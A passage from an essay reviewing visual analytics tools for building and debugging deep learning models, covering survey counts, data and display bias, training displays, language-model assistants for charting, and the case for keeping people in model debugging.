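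La Rosa and colleagues' figure of 10 of 67 counts only direct changes to a deep network, while Xing and colleagues' 111 of 184 covers any kind of model and includes correcting a label or choosing a sample. Xing and colleagues also excluded papers without human interaction in the machine learning workflow. The two figures therefore don't show that steering has quadrupled. Within their own collection, however, Xing and colleagues report that actions inside the tool became more common, appearing in roughly 65% of papers from 2022 to 2025.

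One survey concludes that it provides "unequivocal evidence" for the merits of visual analytics in machine learning. Its counts can't support so strong a claim, because they record what tool developers reported users doing, not whether the models improved or whether users would have made the same changes after reading a table of results.

The 28 papers without an action aren't necessarily failures, since an auditor may need to understand a model without having permission to change it. Only about 15 papers describe tools that save or manage successive runs, which is a more practical gap. A user who changes the learning rate, removes some images and then adds a layer will struggle to tell which change helped unless the tool records each run.

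### Bias in the data and in the display

Representation bias can come from the training data, which may contain too few examples of some cases, or from the display, which may distort the data it shows. The two can reinforce each other. Suppose 2% of a dataset's photographs show foxes in snow, and a model correctly labels half of these and 96% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is still about 95%, and a display of 100 randomly sampled photographs would include only about two that show foxes in snow.

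Xing and colleagues' collection contains no work on fairness from 2016 to 2018, but such work has grown since. However, most tools help users find a problem only after training. Of the 118 development tools, 33 show data from the preparation stage, so Xing and colleagues recommend showing missing values, class balance and disagreement between labels before training begins.

Of the 36 data-labelling tools in the study, 22 show neither the correct labels nor the model's predictions. Xing and colleagues advise showing the prediction and its confidence so that people can concentrate on doubtful cases, but they also ask whether seeing the prediction would sway people's judgement. If the model labels a fox in snow as a dog and a hurried person accepts this, retraining will reinforce the mistake. A tool could hide the prediction until the person has answered, then ask them to look again only if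 their answer differs from it.

Researchers can already measure the distortion in two-dimensional maps, so the remaining problem there is mostly one of practice.

### Live displays and the lag behind new models

Live displays of simple measurements, such as TensorBoard's loss charts, work for almost any network. More detailed displays are specialised: DeepEyes examines convolutional filters, SentryCam maps the representations of classifiers, and UNIPO follows reinforcement learning in language models. La Rosa and colleagues found that watching training in real time was "barely present" in their sample, though they excluded monitoring tools, which must partly explain the finding.

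A general tool would need a standard way to obtain activations and gradients from any network. To load their own model, people often have to follow separate instructions for each tool. La Rosa and colleagues propose a shared software layer between deep learning libraries and visualisation libraries, which would also make it easier to adapt existing tools to new models. Public code would help too, but of the 23 systems that have it, the survey team judged only 12 easy to extend.

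They also measured the time between a model's first publication and the appearance of a visual tool that explained it. The median was four years, and the middle half of the gaps ranged from two to six years. BertViz appeared in the same year as the language models it explained, while two tools from 2020 dealt with recurrent networks introduced 23 years earlier.

The median gap for transformers was only two years, which La Rosa and colleagues take as a sign of growing interest. Part of the difference arises because transformers appeared in 2017 and the survey was published in 2023, so a gap of 10 or 20 years was impossible. The calculation also excludes models that still had no tool, which makes every median look shorter.

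Visualisation researchers have since turned to language models. Transformers, including language models, were the most common subject in Xing and colleagues' collection for 2022 to 2025. Developers release new models every few months, so even a two-year gap is long. A tool built for one transformer may still work on a newer one if the architecture is similar and the weights are public. If a company offers a model only as a service, users need a tool such as LLM Analyzer, which requires only inputs and outputs.

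### Language models as analysis assistants

Language models can also help people use visual tools. Hutchinson, Jianu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Foundation model assisted visual analytics* that such tools require skill in analysis, visualisation and the subject being studied, which makes them too difficult for many people to use. A language model assistant could create a chart on request, describe what it shows, or change the view and highlight part of it.

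In most successful charting systems, the language model writes code or a chart specification, which ordinary software then turns into a picture. A user might ask for recall on foxes by epoch, receive a line chart and check the code if the chart looks wrong. This approach limits the assistant to charts that the chosen language can express. An image generator could draw almost anything, but its output would be a static picture without linked views.

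In *State of the Art of LLM-Enabled Interaction with Visualization*, Brossier, Isenberg and colleagues (2026) reviewed 48 papers and identified gaps in help with reading visualisations and in meaningful evaluation of systems that combine language models with visualisation. They warn that language models invent findings, carry biases from their training data and handle space, time and relationships in a display poorly. Trouble with time would seriously limit the usefulness of language models for studying how a deep learning model changes. However, the research cited for these weaknesses dates from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may read charts much better. Charts drawn from known numbers would make this easy to test.

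A language model assistant can often answer questions about a training record without looking at a visualization. Suppose a user asks when a classifier began to confuse cars with trucks. To answer from ConfusionFlow's heatmap, the assistant has to judge shades of colour. If it instead writes a query for the first epoch with more than 20 such errors, the answer is exact and the user can inspect the query. The threshold of 20 is still a choice, and any explanation the assistant adds, such as a learning rate that was too high, has to be tested separately.

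Typed instructions are already common for another purpose, which is improving a deployed language model's answers by rewording the prompt. Xing and colleagues found hardly any papers from before 2022 that use typed instructions, but they list 20 recent ones, many of them for this purpose. Most tools of this kind provide a text box and an output but show hardly anything about why one prompt worked and another failed.

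### Automating the analysis or keeping a person in it

Much of the work in visual analytics is repetitive, and a program can compare every class at every checkpoint, which would tire a person. People also overlook plainly visible faults, as the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study did. After pointing out a suspicious pattern, a program could also rerun the model without the suspected filter or images and report the result. As language models get better at writing code and running experiments, they can take over more of this work.

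Xing and colleagues use information theory to argue for a human role in model development. Developers must search an enormous number of possible models, and human knowledge narrows the search. Suppose an engineer is considering 10 architectures, 5 learning rates, 5 batch sizes and 20 ways of cleaning the data. Trying every combination takes 5,000 training runs. If the engineer can see from a display that wrong labels cause most of the errors, they can keep the other settings fixed and try only the 20 ways of cleaning the data. A single accuracy score wouldn't show the cause of the errors, and reading all the raw data would take too long, so a visual display is a useful compromise.

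Reducing the search can also exclude the best model, a weakness in the argument that Xing and colleagues partly acknowledge. The engineer may be wrong about the labels. A program could also find the label problem itself, so the example shows the value of a good diagnosis more than the need for a person to make it.

The better reason to keep a person involved is that people know things the data does not record. A program may detect that a camera's images changed, but a staff member may know that someone moved the camera. People also have to decide what the model is for and which mistakes matter most. Even with an automated search, someone has to choose the objective and limits.

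How people use the tool also matters. AIhub's *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks* (2022) describes research at Oregon State University in which participants found markedly more bugs once the researchers told them to use the tools in a more structured and rigorous way. The instructions might have helped without the tools too, but the result suggests a sensible way to divide the work. The program could supply the procedure, search the whole record and run the tests, while the person judges doubtful labels, adds outside knowledge and approves changes to the model.

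This combination may not beat a program working alone. In the studies that Bansal and colleagues reviewed, people with an AI's advice never did better than the AI by itself. An experiment with planted faults, like the one outlined in the previous section, could test this for model debugging if it also measured how well an automated search finds the faults, both alone and with the engineers.
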